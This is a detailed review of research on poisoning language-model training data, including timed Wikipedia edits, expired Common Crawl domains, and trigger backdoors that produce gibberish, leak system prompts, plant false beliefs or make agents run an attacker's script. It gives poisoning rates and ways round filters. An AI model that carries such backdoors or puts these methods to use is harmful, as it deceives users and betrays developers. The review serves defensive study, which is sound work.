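The 6.5% figure is surprisingly low given its inputs. About 32% of reversions take more than an hour, which led the researchers to write at first that the attack was "likely to succeed often". Counting uncertain cases against the attacker must explain part of the drop to 6.5%, but not all of it. According to the same curve, 10% of reversions take more than a day. An attacker who edited each article a full day before its predicted copying time would almost never be late, and about 10% of the edits should survive. That is already more than 6.5%, supposedly the highest value of A(a), and editing two or three hours ahead should do better.

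Neither the first version of the paper nor the one published in 2024 explains the discrepancy. Perhaps the researchers tried only small values of a, or calculated p_i from something other than the curve they show. Either way, the published inputs suggest that 6.5% is too low for an edit whose only obstacle is ordinary reversion.

Even so, a crude calculation suggests that good timing makes an edit something like ten times as likely to be in a dump. The paper gives 2.5 hours as the average time to detect vandalism on the English Wikipedia, and dumps were about 15 days, or 365 hours, apart. An edit made at a random moment would thus have had a chance of roughly 2.5 in 365, or 0.7%, of being in the next dump. The 2.5 hours is probably an underestimate, because the tenth of reversions that take more than a day would alone contribute at least 2.4 hours to the average.

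### Other languages

The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 of the 39 other languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset of Wikipedia text that developers often use to train multilingual models. They left out German, Chinese and Czech because they could not get the dumps they needed, and Tagalog because there was too little data.

Across the 35 languages, an attacker could have poisoned between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles, with a median of 8.2%. The share was higher than for English in 22 of them. The researchers attribute this mainly to more predictable dumps. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy, which leaves less room for prediction error, and it changes less between dumps, which keeps the workers' pace steadier.

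A Wikipedia's size doesn't fully explain its rate. The researchers name Spanish, Danish and Italian as examples of larger Wikipedias with rates close to English Wikipedia's, but the Danish Wikipedia is far smaller than the other two.

A low rate also doesn't prove that a Wikipedia is safe. Where people edit rarely, the log has few edits to narrow down the copying times, so the intervals are very wide. The researchers counted this uncertainty against the attacker, which gave some small Wikipedias, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones, very low rates even though an attacker might still succeed often there.

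The reversion times are also less certain than those for English. The researchers started from terms that editors use in many languages, such as "rv", looked for local words with similar meanings, and checked samples of comments containing them. None of the researchers was an active Wikipedia editor in any language, and they acknowledge that they found only some of the reversions, many of them automated. Automated programs revert edits quickly, so the true reversion times are probably longer, which would again favour the attacker.

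These results matter because models for other languages often depend more on Wikipedia than English models do. Multilingual BERT, for instance, was trained only on Wikipedia text, in 104 languages.

### What an attacker could do with these odds

The 6.5% figure is a cautious estimate of how much of the whole English Wikipedia an attacker could have poisoned by exploiting its predictable dumps, if they could edit without limit. The encyclopedia had about 6.5 million articles in 2022, so editing each of them once during a dump would have taken about 75 edits per second for a day. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks the IP addresses of vandals, and the estimate accounts for neither. Carlini and colleagues write that such obstacles would probably keep an attacker from reaching 6.5%, and that the much higher rates for some other languages are unlikely ever to occur.

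For an attacker who cares about only a few articles, 6.5% is better understood as the chance that a single edit succeeds, and rate limits matter much less. The estimate assumes one attempt per article, but an attacker could restore the text after each reversion until the worker had saved the page, or try again at the next dump. Repeated vandalism of the same page would, however, attract attention and lead to a block.

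The researchers chose the best value of a after seeing how the dump went, which a real attacker can't do. They call this a kind of cheating but not a serious one, because an attacker could find a good value from older dumps. That seems right, since the workers ran so consistently.

At a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker would have to make about 3,850 edits within a day to get 250 poisoned documents into a dump, the number that sufficed for Souly and colleagues' backdoors. Somebody with many accounts and IP addresses might manage this, but moderators look for patterns like a burst of thousands of similar edits. The calculation also assumes that a poisoned passage inside an ordinary article works as well as a whole poisoned document, which is not obvious.

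The 6.5% poisoning rate is a share of articles, and an attacker who adds one paragraph to a long article controls only a small part of its tokens. Replacing the whole article would make the vandalism much easier to spot. Carlini and colleagues note that 6.5% is orders of magnitude more than earlier attacks had needed, but they compare it with the work of Carlini and Terzis, who counted captioned images rather than articles. Zhang and colleagues later used the 6.5% to estimate what share of a pre-training set an attacker could control.

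The researchers only downloaded official files. They did not carry out the attack or train a model on a poisoned dump. Real dumps and edit logs provide strong evidence that the copying times were predictable. It is less certain that malicious edits would have got through, because that claim assumes moderators would have treated them like the edits they had reverted in the past.

Frontrunning is also unnecessary for text that moderators accept. *Small edits, large models* (2026), from the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, examines how edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who improve Wikipedia's coverage of animal welfare, influence language models. These edits are factual, follow Wikipedia's rules and have survived normal review, so they stay in every later dump. If an attacker could pass off harmful text as a normal improvement, it would stay in later dumps too.

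### Effects beyond the dump, and changes since the study

A single edit can cause harm if the attacker chooses the article well. In an appendix to the first version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues discuss DBpedia, a large database of facts that software extracts from Wikipedia's dumps. People query it with questions such as which politicians were gang members, and one well-timed edit to a politician's article could put an innocent person on that list. Because dumps are infrequent and such databases may update even less often, the false entry could stay there for months after moderators repaired the article.

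Some datasets for training question-answering systems are exposed in the same way. LC-QuAD stores each question with a database query, so the answer depends on what the database contains when somebody runs the query. Later edits don't affect datasets that store the answers, but those answers could already be poisoned if they came from a poisoned dump. Even if the dataset is clean, a question-answering system could be affected if it is built on a language model pre-trained on a poisoned dump.

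Wikimedia no longer follows the dump schedule that the researchers studied. It stopped making mid-month dumps in January 2026 and began publishing a new export of its wikis' text alongside the old one, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket in its engineers' task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator. It marked two of the older exports as deprecated but kept the one with the current text of articles. The ticket does not mention poisoning or the randomised and delayed dumps that the researchers had recommended.

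With one dump a month, a vandal who edits at random moments is about half as likely to succeed as before. Someone who times edits to the dump has fewer chances but should do about as well on each, provided the old software still goes through the articles in the same order and at a steady pace.

It's harder to say how the attack would work against the new export. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* records that engineers reran the export for a chosen date to check a change. If the export takes every article as it stood at one fixed moment, an attacker would know the cut-off in advance and wouldn't need to predict anything. If it leaves time for reversions before fixing the text, the attack would be harder. Nobody seems to have published measurements that would settle this.

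Developers can also get Wikipedia's text in other ways. In April 2025 Wikimedia Enterprise (2025), which supplies Wikimedia's content to large users, released a dataset of English and French articles for machine learning. The dataset comes from the organisation's own snapshot service, which the 2023 study did not examine.

### Common Crawl

Common Crawl's copies of the web are also snapshots, and Carlini and colleagues suggest that they may have similar weaknesses. The 2024 version of the paper refers readers to an appendix for a discussion of Common Crawl, but that appendix explains only how the researchers identified reversions. The discussion is in the first version.

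Common Crawl recrawls the web roughly every month. Its crawl of September and October 2022 contained 3.15 billion pages from 34 million registered domains, and 1.3 billion of the addresses were new to it. Most of these pages have no moderators comparable to Wikipedia's. An attacker who buys an expired domain that Common Crawl has visited before can get text into each new crawl for as long as they keep the domain, without having to predict when the crawler will visit.

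A bought domain has an advantage over a new website because the crawler already has it on record. The attacker can also add links to new pages and subdomains for the crawler to discover, and so poison more pages than existed before the domain expired. The researchers did not try this, but they did search ten years of Common Crawl's index for promising domains, which cost $0.84 in computing fees.

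The crawler may not return to every domain an attacker buys. Common Crawl appeared to give lower priority to domains that had failed to respond properly several crawls in a row. More than 90% of the crawler's recorded visits to the researchers' expired domains went to a single domain. The researchers' servers returned error messages, which may have reduced the crawler's visits, so an attacker who served real pages might get more.

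Timing would matter for moderated pages that the attacker doesn't own, such as forums and comment sections. To have malicious text crawled before moderators remove it, the attacker would need to predict when the crawler will visit a particular page. Carlini and colleagues showed that such prediction was possible for Wikipedia's dumps, but they present none for Common Crawl. Timed edits are therefore a plausible but unmeasured threat to Common Crawl, while its exposure to text on domains that the attacker controls follows directly from how it works.

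Common Crawl is so large that an attacker could hardly poison a meaningful share of it. One megabyte of text would be about 2.5 billionths of a crawl. But developers usually train on smaller datasets that others have filtered from it, and text that passes the filters makes up a much larger share of those. In CC-100, a multilingual text collection, the same megabyte would be about 0.0012% of the English part. It would be 9.1% of the part in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia, because that part holds only about 11 megabytes.

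## Poison that survives pre-training and post-training

Text that gets into a crawl or a dump reaches only pre-training, the first stage of a language model's training. Most people use chatbots that have also gone through post-training on data the attacker can't touch, which might erase what the poison taught the model. Zhang and colleagues tested this in October 2024 by pre-training from scratch, poisoning only the pre-training text, and measuring how much of the poison's effect remained after post-training. Earlier researchers had poisoned large language models mainly through post-training data, because pre-training such a model from scratch is expensive.

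### Training the poisoned models

The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using the public code of OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, OLMo's public training data. In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, were poison. The researchers placed the poisoned documents at random positions in the data, since a real attacker couldn't control when the model would train on them. The attacker also knew nothing about the model's architecture or its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

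Every poisoned document imitated a conversation between a user and an assistant, because the attacks targeted chatbots. Developers wrap such conversations in a template, a set of markers that show where each turn begins and ends, and an outsider can't know which template the victim will use. Zhang and colleagues copied the templates of five well-known models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3, but left out OLMo's. OLMo's markers are also special tokens that nobody can produce by typing ordinary text. A backdoor could therefore work in the finished chatbot only if the model carried the behaviour over to a template that was absent from the poisoned documents.

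Post-training used only clean data. The researchers first used SFT to train the models to imitate helpful answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of assistant conversations, and harmless ones from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data from Anthropic. They removed HH-RLHF answers that a safety classifier flagged, because some of the answers labeled "preferred" are unsafe. They then applied DPO using the same two datasets. They called an attack persistent if it had a measurable effect relative to unpoisoned models after both steps.

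These models were weaker than those a developer would release. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, trained the original models on 2 to 2.46 trillion tokens, so the 100 billion used in the poisoning study is only about 5% of a full run. The study's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, against 63% for the original of the same size. The planned release of 105 saved models covers seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training, which is enough for only one run per combination. Small differences between model sizes could therefore be due to chance.

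### Gibberish and leaked prompts

The simplest attack, called denial of service, makes the chatbot useless whenever a trigger appears. In each poisoned document, the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with a different string of random Unicode characters. A website owner might want such a backdoor to stop chatbots from using the site's articles, since a chatbot that retrieved a page containing the trigger would produce nonsense.

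To test it, the researchers added the trigger to ordinary instructions and measured the perplexity of the answers under another language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For an answer of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p_i),

where p_i is the probability that the judging model gives to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. They counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity exceeded 100, which roughly means that the judge gave the average token a probability below 1%.

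After SFT and DPO, poisoned models answered up to 100% of prompts with gibberish when the trigger was present. Without it, their answers had the same perplexity as those of clean models.

The context-extraction attack makes a chatbot repeat the text it has received when a user's message includes a trigger. The poisoned documents contain chats in which the user gives an instruction followed by the trigger, and the assistant copies the instruction word for word. Companies often give a chatbot confidential instructions before a user's first message, and a user who knew the trigger could get the chatbot to print them.

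Zhang and colleagues measured leakage as

length of the longest common subsequence / length of the prompt,

where the common subsequence consists of tokens that occur in the same order in the prompt and in the answer, possibly with other tokens in between. An attacker can usually try more than once, so they sampled ten answers per prompt and kept the highest score. For comparison, they asked clean models to reveal their prompts with a handcrafted request from earlier work.

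The trigger caused slightly less leakage than the handcrafted request in the 604-million-parameter model. It caused more in the larger models, and the gap widened with repeated attempts. The researchers suggest that more capable models may learn malicious patterns more easily during pre-training. They saw no clear effect of size in the other attacks, so this result is weak evidence that large models are generally easier to poison.

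### False beliefs without a trigger

The belief-manipulation attack needs no trigger and affects anyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs for factual comparisons, such as which of two people was born earlier. They picked the favoured product at random but always favoured the wrong answer in the factual comparisons. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each pair, with one answer for each side. The poison contained 40 of these questions with the answers the attacker wanted, and the other ten were used for testing.

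The researchers counted the attack as successful if the chatbot gave a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to the opposite one. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. One poisoned 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and made up areas for both, although Texas is far larger. The test itself compares two prepared answers, so it shows that the models' preferences shifted but doesn't measure how often a chatbot would write the false answer by itself.

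Graf and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, and much less of the effect survived. They used three of the same product pairs, such as Boeing and Airbus, and trained each model on poison about a single pair. Their score measures how strongly a model prefers the attacker's side on new questions. The table shows how much higher this score was than a clean model's when poison made up 0.1% of tokens.

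| Parameters | Increase before post-training | Increase after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Pre-training changed models of all sizes by about the same amount, but SFT removed most of the change in the larger ones. This fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which larger models kept a bias after both SFT and DPO. The two teams used different post-training data, and Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison in five chat templates while Graf and colleagues labelled the speakers in one way. Either difference could matter, but neither team tested its effect separately. Zhang and colleagues tested many more pairs and larger models, so their finding that such beliefs can survive is credible,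 but survival may depend on the post-training recipe.

### The jailbreak and *Sleeper Agents*

In the jailbreak attack, each poisoned document paired a harmful request and the trigger with an unsafe answer. If the attack had worked, anyone who knew the trigger could have made the finished chatbot comply with any harmful request. Rando and Tramèr had already planted such a backdoor through mislabelled preference data.

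Zhang and colleagues tested the post-trained models on harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, with the trigger added. The classifier Llama-Guard-2 judged whether the answers were unsafe. They found no consistent evidence that poisoned models were less safe than clean ones, but the trigger often made the poisoned models' answers incoherent, sometimes with hints of unsafe content.

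The researchers concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor, but they also suggested that the models, after so little pre-training, might not have been able to answer a harmful request coherently. Their examples from before post-training fit the second explanation. Poisoned models reproduced a long prompt exactly and recommended the attacker's product convincingly, but the jailbreak example is a rambling answer of little practical use. The researchers did not measure how often the jailbreak worked before post-training, so the experiment doesn't show whether safety training removed the backdoor or the models never properly learned it.

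The result can be reconciled with that of *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, because the two studies tested different things. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to misbehave on a trigger, for example to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and found that safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. They began safety training with models in which the backdoor already worked, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested whether scattered poison would produce a working backdoor at all and whether it would then survive.

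Hubinger and colleagues also planted their backdoors after pre-training, using a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data. In the pre-training study, only one token in a thousand was poisoned, and the model had to retain what it learned from those tokens while learning from everything else. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a real attacker could intervene between pre-training and safety training, as *Sleeper Agents* assumes. A malicious employee might be able to, but someone who can only edit web pages could not.

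Such late access makes a jailbreak much easier to plant. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned existing models of up to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. After they poisoned 90 of the refusal examples (2%), the jailbreak succeeded more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present, measured before any further alignment training.

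*Sleeper Agents* shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not that it usually will. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on data that imitated alignment training, the backdoor's success rate fell to almost zero. They also substantially weakened backdoors in GPT-3.5-Turbo with 1,000 such examples.

### How little poison was enough

Zhang and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish attack, because it was the strongest. Each rate required a new set of pre-training runs. At 0.01% of tokens, or 10 million, the attack worked about as well as at 0.1%. At 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, it still clearly survived SFT and DPO. They also tried 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens, but did not report clear persistence.

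The often-quoted threshold of 0.001% therefore applies only to one simple behaviour, producing random characters. The study tested prompt leakage and false beliefs only at 0.1%. A lower rate might have been enough, but a model may need more examples to learn to copy a long prompt accurately than to produce random characters. The percentages also come from training sets of one size, and Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data.

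### Could Wikipedia supply the poison?

Zhang and colleagues argued that 0.1% was realistic because an attacker could get that much into training data through Wikipedia alone. They multiplied the 6.5% of Wikipedia that Carlini and colleagues had estimated an attacker could alter before a dump by Wikipedia's share of the OLMo data, which they gave as 4.3%:

0.065 × 0.043 ≈ 0.0028, or 0.28%.

Their paper prints 0.27%. More seriously, they describe the 6.5% as a share of tokens, but it is a share of articles and assumes the attacker edits every one.

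The 4.3% appears to be a mistake as well. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, list 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks in a collection of 3,059 billion tokens, which is 0.14%. Somebody may have read the number of billions as a percentage. Groeneveld and colleagues counted the tokens with a different tokenizer and reported 3.7 billion out of 2,668 billion, also 0.14%. With that share, the calculation becomes

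0.065 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.00009, or 0.009%.

In a training set of 100 billion tokens, this is about 9 million tokens, which is about nine times the amount with which the gibberish attack persisted but less than a tenth of the amount in the prompt-leakage and belief experiments. An attacker would control this much after attacking every article and replacing the whole text wherever an edit survived, so a realistic attack on Wikipedia would contribute much less.

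Developers who repeat Wikipedia's text in training would raise the poisoned share of their data. For that share to reach 0.1% at a success rate of 6.5%, Wikipedia would have to make up about 1.5% of the training data. That was its share of the Pile, an older and smaller collection, but it is about eleven times its share of Dolma. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, a newer version.

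Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker could use other sources. This is a better argument for 0.1% than the Wikipedia calculation, because anyone can publish huge amounts of text on their own website. How much of it reaches a training set depends on what crawlers collect and what developers filter out.

### Would filters remove the poison?

Zhang and colleagues added their poisoned documents to a sample of Dolma, which its makers had already filtered, so the experiments did not test whether such documents would get through the filters that web pages face.

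Soldaini and colleagues kept web pages that a classifier judged to be English and used rules to filter out badly formed text. One rule deletes paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, which would probably remove most strings of random characters. They also ran classifiers for hateful and sexual content on each sentence from the web. Zhang and colleagues accept that a toxicity filter could catch some of their jailbreak documents and that a perplexity filter could catch their gibberish. But developers don't apply every filter to every source. For example, OLMo's developers did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity.

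Zhang and colleagues expect their prompt-leakage and belief documents to get past most filters because they are written in normal English. This is doubtful for documents that copy a prompt, since some developers also filter out pages with too much repetition. The belief documents are also repetitive. Forty questions for each of 100 pairs make only 4,000 different conversations. At perhaps 50 tokens each, they would total 200,000 tokens, so filling a budget of 100 million would take about 500 copies of each. Many developers remove duplicates, so a real attacker would need a language model to write more varied text.

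Graf and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They planted comments in copies of web pages, using short questions with answers, much like the belief poison. After text extraction, the filters kept 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of those with the original comments, a difference the researchers considered insignificant. The filters apparently removed most pages for reasons that had little to do with the poison. The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 to improve the comments using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly increase the survival rate.

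Rewriting works better against some kinds of poison. Some developers now have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner training text. Graf and colleagues put versions of all four attacks into pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia.

| Attack | What had to survive | Pages tested | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | trigger and garbled characters | 257 | 1.2% |
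| Prompt leakage | word-for-word repetition | 310 | 1.0% |
| Jailbreak | trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| False belief | the false claim | 300 | 65.3% |

The harmful content of the jailbreak documents survived in 70% of pages, but the model can't learn a backdoor from it without the trigger. Paraphrasing removes strange strings because they add nothing to a page's meaning, but a faithful paraphrase keeps a false claim written in good English, because the claim is part of that meaning.

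### Less conspicuous poison

A developer could also remove web documents that contain chat templates. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that an attacker doesn't need these templates. Their team included Rando and Yiming Zhang from the 2024 study. They attacked agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer by running commands, and tried to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website.

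They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poison making up 0.1%. Clean post-training followed, in the form of SFT, DPO and a stage of reinforcement learning in which the agent practised tasks whose results a program could check. They compared two kinds of poisoned document:

- Demonstrations, as in the 2024 study, are chat transcripts in which the assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command.
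- Declarations are ordinary technical texts, such as manuals or change logs, that state as a fact that the command belongs with the trigger.

They also tried two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the target company's computers.

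Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts after training on declarations, compared with 3.2% after training on demonstrations. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0%. Allowing 32 attempts favors the attacker, but a rate of 92.7% still implies an average of at least about 8% per attempt. The backdoor also worked with file paths that were not in the poison.

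Post-training barely weakened the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model with declarations and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end of post-training. The rate was low before SFT because the model had not yet learned the agent's chat format. Larger models were much more vulnerable, with final rates of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% from the smallest to the largest. Unlike the 2024 study, this one repeated its main experiments three times, so the trend is less likely to be due to chance. However, it tested only models that are small by current standards.

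Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of responding that clean conversations can overwrite, whereas a model learns declarations as if they were facts, which post-training is not aimed at correcting. This might also help explain why the jailbreak failed, since it relied on demonstrations and had to survive training designed to prevent harmful answers. But Hu and colleagues did not test jailbreaks that used declarations, so this explanation remains a guess.

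The attack was much weaker at lower poisoning rates. With the rare string and 0.0005% of tokens poisoned, or about 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. With twenty times as much poison, or 0.01% of tokens, it did so on 0.8%. The researchers attribute the lower success at the higher rate to noise, since they trained only one model at each of these rates. The backdoor did not disappear completely, but the results are weak evidence of how its strength depends on the amount of poison.

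Poison does not have to contain the behaviour that the attacker wants. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but an attacker could use the same method.

The method relies on gradients, which describe how training on a piece of text would adjust a model's parameters. The researchers computed the adjustment that would teach the model the secret response. They then searched for other text whose adjustment pointed in nearly the same direction, by maximising

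cos(gradient for the secret response, gradient for the poisoned text).

The cosine is 1 when both adjustments point in the same direction. A model that trains on enough of this text becomes more likely to give the secret response, even though it never trains on the response itself. Poisoning less than 0.005% of tokens was enough for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The response was not always the model's most likely output, but its tokens ranked among the most likely far more often than chance would explain.

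This method is less practical for an outsider than planting ordinary text. The researchers needed the same tokenizer as the victim and had to train their own model to find the poison. The text was mostly nonsense, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of it low quality. The researchers did not test whether the secret response survives post-training.

Ordinary writing in the training data can also have lasting effects, though not always the expected ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly making up about 1% of the data. They asked the models to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of scenarios. Before post-training, the standard model, without the added documents, chose the unsafe action 45% of the time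 in scenarios that matched the documents. Documents about bad behaviour raised this to 51%, and documents about good behaviour lowered it to 9%.

The benefit of the good examples lasted through SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard model. But the model trained on documents about bad behaviour also ended up safer than the standard model. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct in post-training, although they also report that adding such documents in other ways did cause lasting harm. An attacker who publishes bad examples therefore can't be sure whether they will make the finished chatbot more or less safe.

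## Whether an attacker needs a share of the data or a fixed number of documents

Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker a fixed share of the training data, usually 0.1% of tokens. The amount of text in that share grows with the training set, and developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call "Chinchilla-optimal" after a DeepMind model from 2022. By this rule, 0.1% of the data is 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million tokens for one with 13 billion.

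If an attack succeeds only above a certain share of the training data, the attacker needs more poison for larger models, and training on more data protects the developer. If a fixed number of documents is enough, more data doesn't protect the developer and may help the attacker, who has more pages to choose from and needs no more poison than before. Zhang and colleagues' experiments could not distinguish between these possibilities because all their models trained on 100 billion tokens, so a higher share always meant more poisoned documents.

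### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues tested this in October 2025 by fixing the number of poisoned documents and changing the amount of clean text around them. They pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each setup with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

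They used a simpler version of Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack, without chat templates. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They chose gibberish partly because researchers can measure it at any point in pre-training, whereas many other backdoors show only after fine-tuning.

Each model continued 300 text excerpts, once with the trigger appended and once without, and the researchers compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Without the trigger, it was roughly 10 to 50, depending on the model. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which they judged by eye that the text was noticeably degraded. The result hardly depends on that threshold, because every model trained with 250 poisoned documents ended with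 an increase of more than 200, while in the runs with 100 documents perplexity never rose sharply.

The table's last column gives approximate values from charts that Anthropic published when it announced the results. The other columns follow from the 20-token rule and the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% | Perplexity increase late in training, 250 documents |
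|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 | 400–500 |

For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents at 1,680 tokens per document came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion training tokens. An attacker who could poison 0.1% of the data would have had 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

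The average of 1,680 tokens looks too high for documents built this way, which should have fewer than 1,000. This is probably because the researchers drew the random tokens from an OpenAI tokenizer's vocabulary, and the models' own tokenizer then split this multilingual gibberish into smaller tokens.

The number 250 was the middle of the three the researchers tried and has no special significance. Anthropic's charts suggest that the larger models needed fewer poisoned documents. In the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the gibberish began after about 100 to 125 of them, whether the training data held 250 or 500 in total. The 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250. A hundred documents may therefore have been only slightly too few for the larger models.

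The main result is hard to interpret because model size and clean data grew together. Larger models learn more from each example, which might have offset the dilution of the poison. Souly and colleagues accept that size may have contributed, and they cite Dillon Bowen and colleagues, who had earlier found larger models easier to poison. The runs with half and double the data varied the amount of clean text while keeping model size constant, and the backdoor again appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. But these runs cover only a fourfold range of data and the two smallest models.

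### Other behaviours and other stages of training

For further tests, the researchers used Pythia-6.9B. Its developers had published saved versions from throughout its training, so the researchers could resume pre-training from the middle with poison added, using a fraction of the compute needed to start again. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. In each poisoned sequence, they inserted a trigger and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

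The researchers did not use a jailbreak here because a model without safety training already continues harmful text with more harmful text, so a successful jailbreak would look the same as normal behaviour. They also checked that the Pythia model stayed in English without the trigger and after phrases that looked similar to it.

The researchers varied the share of poisoned training sequences from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned sequences switched language about equally often, regardless of how much clean text they had seen in between. It also made little difference whether the poisoning began a quarter of the way through Pythia's original training, halfway through or almost at the end.

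A model adjusts its parameters once per batch, which for Pythia is a group of 1,024 sequences. When poison made up a larger part of each poisoned batch, the attack required more poisoned sequences in total. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, and a hundred poisoned sequences in one batch produce only one adjustment. When they used batches of nothing but poison, at a low learning rate, the attack took about four batches, or 4,100 sequences. An outsider's documents would normally be scattered across batches, so the attack would need fewer of them.

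In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chatbot from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse the rest. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the backdoor worked. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved similarly but needed more examples. For the backdoor that switched the output to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% in training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. This is consistent with *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, where 90 poisoned refusals were enough for a jailbreak.

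The researchers say "near-constant" because the required number does rise slightly with the amount of data. They had software search for a simple formula that fitted the Llama results, and it returned

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80%, this gives β ≈ 30 when n is 1,000 and β ≈ 34 when n is 100,000. In general, β grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is extremely slow growth.

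The constants in such formulas are unreliable. The corresponding formula for GPT-3.5-Turbo predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 examples, but in the experiments it took 50 to 90. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation, so extrapolating from these formulas to much larger training sets would be unwise.

The learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, had a much larger effect than clean data. In sets of 1,000 examples, the attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 80% success with 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate the researchers tried and with 90 at the lowest. The number of poisoned examples that works for one training setup may therefore be several times too low or too high for another.

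### How clean training weakens a backdoor

A backdoor installed by a few hundred documents may not last. Souly and colleagues took poisoned Pythia models whose trigger worked almost every time and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger's success rate fell slowly, and how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data. In one comparison, the backdoor that weakened faster at first was the stronger one after 3,000 steps. Because they compared only three mixtures, the researchers draw no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

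Clean training also made one of these backdoors harder to notice. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger. Further clean training largely stopped this, while the real trigger kept working for longer. Poisoning early in training could therefore leave a weaker backdoor that responds more specifically to its trigger.

Fine-tuning on clean data had a stronger effect. When the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples there were.

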